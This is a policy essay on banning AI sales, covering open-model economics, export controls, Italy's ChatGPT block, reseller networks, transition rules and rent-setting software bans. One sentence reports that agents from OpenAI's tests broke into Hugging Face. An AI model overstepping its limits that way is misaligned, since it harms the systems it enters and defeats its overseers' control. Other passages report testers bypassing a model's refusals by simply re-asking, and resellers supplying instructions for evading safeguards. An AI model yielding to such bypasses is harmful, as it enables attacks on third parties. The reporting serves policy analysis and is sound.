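Of what American companies spend on open models, 89% goes to Chinese ones, including 61% to Moonshot's Kimi. Chinese developers earn much of their income by selling access to models they also give away. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu got 86.5% of its revenue from its platform and API, and MiniMax got 63.4% from its platform and services to businesses. Zhang Youyu, a researcher at Peking University, told 李 that this approach was, for now, an efficient way to win customers.

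Moonshot also had too few computers to meet demand, so it stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines.

Cloud platforms generally owe Chinese developers no fee for hosting their open models, according to research by the firm Rhodium cited in 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Moonshot is seeking a 30% share of the clouds' revenue from its models, and Goldman Sachs expects that other Chinese labs could also start to charge, according to Dina's *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (2026). Meanwhile, investors make up for the missing income. Zhipu raised more than 30 billion yuan by selling shares, over thirty times its revenue in the first half of the year.

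Other developers have a different business to support. Amazon sells cloud computing, and its open model Ergo appears in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Nvidia publishes models that run on the chips it sells. Some developers have no business to support. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has too few speakers to interest most companies.

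The Swiss consortium and the Māori broadcaster could carry on under a sale ban. Nvidia would still have chips to sell, though probably to fewer buyers. Zhipu would lose its main reason to publish if China adopted the ban too, because it could no longer use free models to advertise a paid API.

If Western countries alone banned sales, Chinese developers would keep their home market. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026, or about $71 million. It spent 2.5 times its total revenue on research, roughly $290 million, so losing every foreign customer would have removed revenue equal to about a quarter of its research spending. Investors could replace that money, but they already value these companies on expected future sales. 虎嗅网 puts DeepSeek's valuation at about $163 for each dollar of annualised revenue, compared with $21 for Anthropic. A long ban abroad would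 make such a valuation harder to justify. Chinese developers would probably continue to release models openly, but with less money and less reason to seek foreign users.

### Attackers and defenders

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said such attacks had become cheaper largely because of widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security testers originally developed these frameworks to find weaknesses in their own systems.

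The effect of a sale ban depends a good deal on whether attackers mostly use open models or resold access, and Martin gives no breakdown. A ban that exempts free release would leave open models available, but it could reduce resale, because resellers need a hosted service to resell. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its report is therefore good evidence that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, but weak evidence that open models let attackers do something new.

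AISI found that Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On a simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that its successor, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind. The gap in general ability can be smaller. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

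The open models' safeguards hardly slowed AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A long attempt to break into the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

AISI regards the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. A sale ban that exempted free release would take away much of this time, because defenders could no longer buy the stronger models, but attackers would still have the open ones. However, the open models might improve more slowly. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*, and The Decoder suggests this may help explain Kimi K3's pattern of results on cyber tests. If open developers do depend on distillation,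 taking the strongest hosted models off sale would leave them with less to learn from.

Defenders use open models too. After agents from OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face in July, the company could not use hosted models to analyse the attack, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to the security firm LRQA. No internal data left the company's network, and the model had almost no guardrails against discussing hacking. Attackers would value the same privacy and lack of guardrails. LRQA warns that Hugging Face has an interest in promoting language models.

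Some safety research, including part of AISI's, is impossible without access to model weights. A hospital that runs an open model can keep patient records on site, and the developer cannot suddenly change or withdraw the model. Open models also hold down prices, but only if there are sellers to compete with. If selling AI were banned, most of the models available to the public would be free ones. Researchers would then need them more, and a larger share of misuse would involve them.

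### PGP and Bernstein

The US government has tried before to control software that its author gave away. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypts email so that only the intended reader can open it. He had worked on it for about half a year and missed five mortgage payments. He hurried partly because of a Senate bill urging makers of communications equipment to let the government read people's messages. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a licence.

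Zimmermann charged nothing for his encryption program PGP, and a friend who posted it on an internet discussion group labelled it "US only". It spread abroad within days. In September 1992 volunteers released a better version from Amsterdam and Auckland, beyond the practical reach of American export law. US Customs investigated Zimmermann for about three years. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had exported anything.

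MIT Press published PGP's human-readable source code as a printed book. The export rules did not cover books, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version to rebuild the program. This would not work for a large AI model, because a trillion parameters printed at 1,250 a page would fill 800 million pages.

PGP's history shows how quickly a government can lose control of free software, but it is a poor guide to the supply of new AI models. One man could write PGP on his savings, and a few volunteers could improve it. A leading AI model requires a great deal of money and computing power, so a sale ban could reduce the number of new open models, even though it could not recall those already released.

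Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the same export rules in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed, two to one, in *Bernstein v. United States* in May 1999. The majority reasoned that scientists use source code to explain ideas to one another. It objected that the licensing scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no adequate court review.

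The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the law concerned what the code did rather than the ideas it expressed.

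None of these cases decides whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Nobody writes weights by hand and hardly anyone can read them, so they resemble compiled machine code more than source code. The *Bernstein* panel did not decide whether machine code is protected. Researchers could answer that they study weights, and that publishing them lets other scientists check a result. Even if courts treat weights as speech, *Corley* suggests that a ban based on what a model can do would be more likely to survive a challenge than a licensing office with wide discretion.

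The EU's legislators accepted that their nudification ban restricts freedom of expression. In recital 14 of the amending regulation, they justified the restriction partly on the ground that it is narrow, since the rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. A ban on publishing every advanced model would need a different justification.

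## Cloud services and access from abroad

A customer with hosted access to a model gets its answers but, unlike someone who downloads it, does not get a copy of the model. For example, an accountant who pays for a chatbot to check tax returns keeps only its replies when her subscription ends.

This is hard to call a sale in the usual legal sense. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, defines a sale as the passing of title from a seller to a buyer for a price, and the accountant gets no title to anything. American tax offices have faced the same problem with ordinary software, and they disagree. New York taxes online access as a sale, on the theory that a customer who can use and direct a program has in effect taken possession of it, while California generally does not. Neither tax rule would bind a court interpreting a ban on AI, but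 two states that have both banned chatbot toys could still define the sale of a chatbot differently.

Hosted access also has no single moment of sale, because the model handles each request separately and the supplier may change it between requests. The text of a ban should specify whether every request counts as a new act of supply, which would cut off existing customers on the day the ban took effect, or whether only the customer's initial sign-up counts.

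The place of supply is uncertain too, because the company, the computers and the customer may be in three different countries. The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by also covering providers and deployers outside the EU when people use their system's output in the EU. The Act would therefore cover a firm that ran a forbidden system in Singapore and emailed the results to Paris.

### How the EU, China and the United States treat access

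The European Commission counts offering access through an API or the cloud as placing on the market. China's government has proposed nearly the opposite rule for exports. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology. They would not cover access through websites, apps, APIs or software-as-a-service platforms, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

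Under the draft, a Chinese developer could let a bank in Jakarta query its model remotely without a licence, but might need one to install the same model on the bank's own servers. Licensing would be simpler for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft's list of outright prohibitions would include the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

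Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the final rules were issued. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). People abroad had been using DeepSeek's models online long before that, and needed no registration to continue.

The Chinese draft's exemption for APIs makes sense if the aim is to keep technology in the country, because users abroad receive a model's answers but not the model itself. A sale ban usually aims to keep customers from using a harmful ability, and API access can undermine that aim as much as selling a copy of the model. The commerce ministry also wants to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software by itself. The exemption looks like a gap in that case, because an attacker needs only the software,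 not the model that wrote it. The gap may close for the strongest models, as Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to them.

American policy has changed more than once. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, advised that supplying computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated foreign nationals' use of a hosted model as an export, even though no weights would have left the company's control. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such an order could also affect companies that build a controlled model into their own tools. If the software automatically sends a foreign employee's request to the model, that could count as an export even when the employee is in the United States.

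That order was temporary. In November the Bureau issued a lasting rule, but it covered chips. Chinese companies could not import the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that a Singapore company, Megaspeed International, sold Chinese firms this kind of access. The government's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), presents the rule as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

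The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and data centres that already had such customers were given 90 days to get one. Computing for the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies is exempt.

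Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The same rule abolished a separate export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025. The United States therefore has a standing rule on renting chips from abroad, but apparently no general rule on using a model from abroad.

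### Duties along the chain

Suppose a country bans the supply of companion chatbots to children in any form, including apps. A start-up abroad downloads an open model that a Chinese company published and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on several thousand friendly conversations. It then rents computers from a large American cloud company to run the model, and sells the chatbot as a phone app for $5 a month.

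| Company | Can it stop access? | What can it see? | Is it in reach of the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the open model | No, once the start-up has its copy | Nothing | Probably not |
| Start-up | Yes, for every user at once | Every conversation, if it keeps records | Only if it has staff, assets or a representative in the country |
| Cloud company | Yes, until the start-up moves to another cloud | The bill and the amount of computing; the conversations only under some arrangements | Usually |
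| App store | It can stop downloads, but not use through a website | The app's description, age rating, reviews and payments | Usually |

The prohibition itself should apply to the start-up, because it has the most knowledge and control. It chose to make a companion for children, and it can switch the chatbot off in a minute. But it is also the company most likely to be out of reach. The cloud company and the app store should not be liable for everything, though they are easier to find and have more to lose. A cloud company liable for every customer's product would have to read its customers' data, including that of hospitals and law firms, or refuse small customers altogether.

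A narrower duty would require the cloud company to know who its larger customers are, forbid banned products in its contracts, and stop serving a product within a few days of a regulator's notice. There are precedents for such duties. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The European Commission already expects providers to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts, as Freshfields reports, but asks only for what is feasible when a provider can't see how customers use a general-purpose system. The November chip rule adds a size threshold that exempts small customers and a duty that begins when an existing customer changes what it does, both of which are useful.

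How much a cloud company can see depends on the service it sells. If it runs the model for the start-up, the requests pass through its software, and it could look for signs that the users are children. If it only rents out bare machines, it may know little more than how much electricity they use. A statute could put heavier duties on running models for customers than on renting out machines. Some start-ups would then choose bare machines to avoid attention, but they would have to do more of the engineering themselves.

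The app store could ask developers to declare any companion chatbot in an app and check the declaration against the age rating. It should also have to remove the app when notified. Removal would leave the app on phones that already have it, so the regulator would want to notify the cloud company on the same day. The start-up would still have its weights and could reappear on another cloud as a website. It would lose most of the children who find their apps by browsing a store. That may be enough for a companion chatbot, but it would not be enough for a hacking tool, whose users are willing to search for it.

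Websites that host models for download can restrict access before any cloud service is involved. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face responded in 2022 when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded a model he had trained on posts from an extremist message board. He had already used a chatbot based on it to post more than 30,000 times on the same board. Visitors could download the model with one click or try it on the site. Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed keeping the download but disabling the easy ways to run the model. The company then decided to block access completely.

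The site had no content policy for such a case. Gorwa and Veale found that model-hosting sites fell in a gap between the laws on platforms and the laws on AI. The operator of such a site can see what the uploader wrote about a model and how often people download it, but not how they then use it. It seems reasonable to require sites to remove models on notice, with a right for researchers to appeal, but not to require them to predict every use of several hundred thousand models.

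### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, then reopened it on 28 April after adding privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of one's data, and an age check. The order was not a sale ban, but the four-week block made it possible for economists to compare people who lost a hosted AI service with people in neighbouring countries who kept it.

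In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' work with the change in Austrian and French users' work over the same days. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effects of anything that influenced all three countries equally.

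The main measure was releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On a typical day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published one. On the first Monday and Tuesday of the block, the Italian share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, relative to the other countries. Over the next three working days, the difference was close to zero.

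The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.5 points gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.2 points, so the true fall could have been anywhere from a tenth to nine tenths of the normal rate. Of four measures, only releases clearly changed. Total activity did not fall, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect. Some programmers may only have delayed their releases from Monday to Thursday.

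Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied how Italians got around the block. They used data on Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and on users of Tor, which hides where a connection comes from. They estimated what would have happened in Italy without the block from a weighted mix of other EU countries, and the use of circumvention tools rose well above that estimate. They think the brief fall in releases probably reflects the time people spent finding a way around the block more than the loss of ChatGPT itself.

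Circumvention also makes a block's effect on productivity look smaller than it is, because some of the "blocked" group still have access. For this reason *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of GitHub users, includes an estimate for the first week alone, when fewer Italians would have found a way around the block. Productivity fell by 8.7%. If half of the programmers had already been using a VPN and lost nothing, the fall among the others would have been about 17%. The real share of VPN users is unknown, although VPN searches returned to normal when the block ended.

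Losing ChatGPT may have helped some programmers and hurt others. Kreitmeir and Raschky's follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Programmers in Italy could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, throughout the ban.

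Investors seem to have taken the block more seriously than the programmers' output would suggest. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies by how much of their work generative AI could affect. During the block, the shares of the more exposed companies returned about 9% less than those of the others. A month of lost productivity is far too small a loss to explain that gap. If a company is worth 20 times its annual profit, a whole month's profit is only 0.4% of its value. Investors may have feared a longer block or stricter rules, or other news may have affected the same companies in the same weeks.

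The Italian evidence on circumvention is the most relevant to a lasting ban. When a service remains available abroad, many people will find a way to use it within days. The productivity figures are much less useful, because programmers expected ChatGPT back and had little reason to change how they worked. Under a permanent ban they might adapt and lose less each month, or they might fall steadily behind competitors abroad as the tools improve. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, and a programmer in 2026 who hands whole days of work to an AI agent would lose much more.

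Italy's second attempt came in January 2025, when the Garante ordered a block on DeepSeek after the Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open weights. OpenAI had accepted the regulator's conditions because it wanted to return to Italy, but a supplier with no office and little revenue there has much less reason to comply.

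### Resale and attempts to block it

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. This amounts to a small-scale sale ban, which the company tries to enforce. In February 2026 it announced in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on the answers.

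The developers got access through commercial resellers, which open many accounts in permitted countries and pass their customers' requests through them. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed one account, the network could replace it. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic has a commercial interest in complaining about its rivals, but it also had little reason to publicize how many fake customers it had served.

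Other resellers use stolen accounts. Microsoft sued a group that had taken customers' API keys, the passwords software uses to identify itself to a hosted service. The group sold access to an image generator, along with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The British finding that AI-assisted attackers use illegal API resellers suggests this trade was still active in the autumn of 2026. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of its size.

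A supplier can try to keep out forbidden customers by checking their location, payment or identity. Checking location costs almost nothing, and OpenAI could apply it to all of Italy overnight, but users can get around it with a VPN. A payment check can reject cards issued in the banned country. That stops many casual users, but it does not affect free accounts, and a reseller can pay with a foreign card and charge its customers in local money.

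Identity checks are harder to fake in bulk. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a network of 20,000 verified organisations would need 20,000 people's documents, though some resellers would buy them. The check also excludes honest users without suitable papers and creates a store of sensitive documents that somebody might steal.

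Even a careful supplier may lack the fact that a law depends on. The June order depended on nationality, which Anthropic had no way of checking, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains. A French citizen may live in Boston and pay with an American card, so neither an address nor a payment card establishes nationality. A sale ban based on customers' location, or on whether they are businesses, would be easier to apply than one based on citizenship.

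All these resellers depend on a service that is lawful somewhere. If only one country banned sales, its residents would be in roughly the same position as Chinese developers who want to use Claude, and resellers would have a new market. If all the large suppliers' home countries joined the ban, resellers would run out of hosted models to resell. China's draft suggests that its government does not plan to join such a ban, since it would leave Chinese companies free to serve customers abroad online.

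### Monitored access or private copies

The case for keeping hosted access lawful is that the supplier can monitor it and end it, as Anthropic did on the day it received the June order. If a ban closes the hosted service, some users will turn to private copies, which the supplier can't monitor.

A ban that closes a hosted model can increase misuse if the supplier monitored it well and some users switch to open models that nobody monitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people try to misuse the hosted model and the supplier stops 90, so 10 succeed. If the ban makes 80 of the 100 give up and 20 download an open model, up to 20 could succeed, twice as many as before. If the supplier had stopped only 30, 70 would have succeeded before the ban. Even if 50 people then switched to open models, the ban would prevent at least 20 cases.

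Let *c* be the share of misuse attempts that the supplier stops, *r* the share of would-be misusers who move to private copies under a ban, and *a* the chance that an attempt with such a copy succeeds. The ban increases misuse if *r* × *a* is greater than 1 − *c*. Better monitoring weakens the case for a ban, because the supplier is already preventing much of what the ban would prevent. The case is stronger if the open models are clearly weaker, because *a* is then lower. The formula leaves out honest customers, who lose the service under any ban. It also leaves out people whom the product harms without any misuse, such as a child who grows attached to a chatbot, and monitoring may help them very little.

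Resale lowers *c*. A supplier may see only that an account sends many requests about network security, when the account serves 40 people, one of whom is a criminal. If the supplier closes the account, all 40 move to another one. Claims about the safety of monitored access therefore deserve less weight the more traffic comes through resellers, and suppliers can only estimate how much does.

The other quantity, *r*, has probably grown since the Italian block. In April 2023 few free models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, so Italians who wanted to keep working as before mostly needed a VPN, and OpenAI could still monitor their use. By late 2026 the best open models were only a few months behind the best closed ones, and a company could rent a machine and run one the same day without breaking a law that covered only sales. A ban on hosted access today would probably send more people to private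 copies than Italy's did, especially those with technical skill and something to hide.

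## Products already in use and companies that build their own

When a sale ban takes effect, many people will already own or rent the products it covers. A hospital will need to know whether it may keep using its scan-reading software, and the software's maker will need to know whether it may still provide repairs. Companies that can no longer buy these products will want to know whether they may build their own.

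### Systems already sold

If the statute doesn't mention existing products, its effect on them depends largely on how they reach the customer. A program installed on a hospital's own computers keeps running because nobody has to supply anything more, but a subscription to a hosted version of the same program may stop the day the ban takes effect.

The prohibitions in the EU's AI Act apply to older systems too, but its rules for high-risk systems mostly exempt those already on the market unless their design changes significantly. This exemption protects owners, though it also gives makers a reason not to fix a poor design.

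A ban on new sales with no rule about updates can leave people with a less safe product than they bought. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million American cars because their driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars a free software update as the remedy. If a law had banned all supply of such systems, paid or free, with no exception for repairs, the recall might have been illegal.

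The danger can grow even while people are throwing the old products away. Take 1,000 hospital devices, with invented numbers. Hospitals retire a tenth of the remaining devices each year, and researchers find three new security flaws a year that nobody may fix. After one year, 900 devices have three flaws each, which gives attackers 2,700 openings. After five years about 590 devices have 8,900. The total peaks at about 10,500 after nine or ten years, when more than 60% of the devices are gone. (If one flaw is enough to take over a device, the risk stops growing sooner.)

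An update rule could let the maker correct faults and security flaws but not add a banned ability. Such a rule is harder to apply to AI than to ordinary software, because developers often fix a model's faults by replacing it with a newer model, which may also be more capable. American medical device regulation offers a partial solution, which is to let a manufacturer file a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing a new application for each one. Under a sale ban, the plan could include a test showing that the updated system is no better than the old one at whatever the law bans.

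A company with no new customers has little reason to keep engineers repairing an old product, so the law should at least let it charge for maintenance. The law could also require support for a fixed number of years, but that would not help if the company went bankrupt. The company could deposit its code and model weights with a third party in advance so that another firm could take over.

| Product | With no transition rule | A possible rule |
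|---|---|---|
| Hosted subscription | May stop on the first day | Existing customers keep access until a fixed date |
| Program on the customer's own computer | Runs on without repairs | The maker may fix faults and security flaws |
| Car with AI driver assistance | The owner may drive it, but the maker may be unable to send a recall fix | The maker must supply safety repairs for a set number of years |
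| Medical device | The hospital may use it but perhaps not replace a broken one | Repairs and like-for-like replacement stay lawful |
| Office software with a built-in assistant | The maker may have to withdraw the whole program | The maker may sell the program without the assistant |
| Second-hand goods | Depends on whether "sale" includes resale | Private owners may resell, but dealers may not |

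A car may also contain a voice assistant that sends each question to a hosted model. An exemption for the car would not keep the assistant working unless it also covered the company that runs the model.

American law gives legislators some freedom to restrict resale. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders in Native American artefacts challenged a ban on selling objects that contained eagle feathers, including objects people had owned before the ban. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation, since they could still keep the objects, display them or give them away. A ban on reselling cars that contain AI software would affect many more people and much more money, so a legislature might not want to restrict resale as far as the law allows.

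Exempting existing products can also defeat a ban. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 exempted weapons and large magazines that people already owned. Criminals' use of large magazines did not fall, and Christopher Koper, who evaluated the law for the Justice Department in 2004, thought the huge stock of exempt magazines was probably the reason. The problem could be worse with software, which does not wear out and is easy to copy. There is no good reason to exempt existing copies of a tool that makes fake nudes of strangers.

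### Building instead of buying

*In-house substitution* means that a company builds a system for itself because it cannot buy one. It favours large companies, because much of the cost of building a system is the same however many people use it.

Suppose an AI system is worth $2,000 a year per employee and a vendor charges $500. A bank with 50,000 employees gains $75 million a year by buying it, and a firm with 200 employees gains $300,000. If building and running an equivalent system costs $40 million a year, the bank still gains $60 million under a sale ban, while the small firm gains nothing. Only companies with more than 20,000 employees would gain by building one. The bank is worse off than before, but it may welcome the ban if its smaller competitors lose the tool.

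Free models reduce the gap. If the small firm can download an open model and run it for $200,000 a year, it keeps $200,000 of its original gain. A sale ban that also covers free release therefore favours large companies more than one that allows it.

Companies can also obtain AI in ways that fall between buying and building. A bank could hire contractors to build a system on its premises, and the drafter has to decide whether their fee pays for a system or for labour. A parent company could build a model and share it with 40 subsidiaries. The bank could even buy the developer, since a ban on selling AI doesn't forbid selling an AI company. A developer that had served thousands of customers would then serve only the bank. Small firms could jointly own a developer, and a legislature that wants to protect them might allow this, but a "cooperative" with a million members would in effect be selling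 AI to them.

AI developers could also compete with their former customers. A company barred from selling a legal research model could open a law firm and have the model do most of the work. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover services in which the system does the work, which would affect every firm that uses AI and has clients.

Competition authorities often deal with a dominant company by requiring it to supply its rivals. A 1956 settlement with the American government, for example, required the telephone monopoly AT&T to license its existing patents to others without royalties. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the settlement led to a lasting rise in innovation by other companies, but not in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T could still exclude rivals. A sale ban would remove this remedy, because the law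 would require each developer to keep its system to itself. Patents differ from AI models in many ways, so the AT&T case is only a rough indication that exclusive in-house use holds back other companies.

A ban on selling AI would reduce the concentration of power in some ways and increase it in others. A few companies now supply most of the AI that businesses buy, and the ban would take away their main income and much of their influence over customers. But companies with other income would keep their systems, as would any government departments the ban exempted. A town council or a small newspaper would not have these systems, and often could not find out how others were using them. A general ban seems more likely to concentrate power than to spread it, unless it leaves good free models available or also restricts use by the largest organisations.

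### Rent-setting software

The American bans on rent-setting software show how a law can cover both sellers and users. RealPage, the largest supplier, collects data on rents and occupancy from many landlords and recommends a rent for each flat. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimate that about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used such software by the end of 2019. The twenty largest management companies all used it.

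San Francisco's *Sec. 37.10C Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited* applies only to software that performs calculations with competitors' non-public data to advise on rents or vacancies. It makes it unlawful to "sell, license, or otherwise provide" such software to landlords in the city, and separately unlawful for a landlord to use it. The ban includes any product with such software built in, but not reports that summarise existing rents without recommending future ones.

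The rule on use applies whether or not the landlord bought the software. A landlord who builds a tool that uses competitors' private data breaks the rule, but one whose tool relies only on data from its own flats does not. The ordinance therefore bars landlords from using in-house tools to cause the harm the city was worried about, but still allows ordinary calculation. It may still favour large landlords, because an owner of 50,000 flats has far more data of its own than an owner of 20.

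The penalties fall mainly on users. Each month of use for each flat counts as a separate violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1,000, so a landlord who used the software for 200 flats for a year could owe $2.4 million. The section doesn't count a seller's violations this way, though the city can make the seller return its profits. Only the City Attorney can sue sellers. Tenants can sue landlords, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ban on Automated Rent-Setting* (2025) gave tenants' organisations the same right.

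San Francisco's ordinance on algorithmic rent pricing took effect in October 2024 and doesn't exempt software that landlords already had. According to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026), many of the local laws likewise forbid landlords to use software they obtained before the law took effect. Spokane forbids landlords to *purchase* the software, which seems to let earlier buyers keep using it. The firm lists fourteen local laws, one of which takes effect in January 2027. Lawsuits under these laws began to appear in July and August 2026, including a San Francisco tenant's case against Greystar, a large property manager.

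New York's amended antitrust law took effect on 15 December 2025. Paul Weiss's *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* explains that a landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that analyses data from several landlords. The law also forbids operating or licensing such software on landlords' behalf. Unlike San Francisco's ordinance, it does not distinguish between public and private data. Violations can bring civil penalties of up to $1 million and criminal prosecution, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). The firm notes that the law does not specify whether it applies retroactively, and that New York courts generally presume that laws do not.

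RealPage sued, and on 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision on landlords' use. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that she treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech. A law that restricts such speech must reasonably fit its goals, and she thought RealPage would likely show that this one did not. She called the decision a "close call". New York has asked her to reconsider, which RealPage opposes, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The injunction covers only part of the law, so the rule on operating and licensing the software apparently still stands.

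If other courts follow Judge Caproni, a general ban on AI sales could face the same challenge. A chatbot produces mostly words, and much of what it writes has nothing to do with commerce, so a court might demand a stronger justification for the ban than for restricting advice on rents.

Berkeley's dispute with RealPage ended without a ruling. The city adopted a ban on sale and use in March 2025, and RealPage sued in April on free speech grounds. Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley’s AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025) reports that the judge declined to block the ban immediately and wanted to know more about the software. The city then suspended the ban, partly to save legal costs, according to the City of Berkeley's *Amend Ordinance Prohibiting the Sale or Use of Coordinated Pricing Algorithms* (2025). It prepared amendments after talks with the company, and the amended ban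 took effect in January 2026. RealPage dropped its suit for good on 14 January. Defending a ban can evidently be expensive for a small city, even one that might have won.

### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim provide the main estimate of how rent-setting software affects rents. They compared buildings that used the software with similar ones that didn't, across 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than those without it. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats.

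This pattern may simply mean that the software responds faster to the market. To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, those buildings charged more and had more empty flats, while the spread of a rival program made no clear difference. Faster responses alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Calder-Wang and Kim then modelled what renters in ten cities were willing to pay, and found that rents were more consistent with landlords maximising their joint profits than with each maximising its own. They estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million homes in 2019, or about $1.5 billion a year, though the rounded figures multiply to nearer $1.3 billion.

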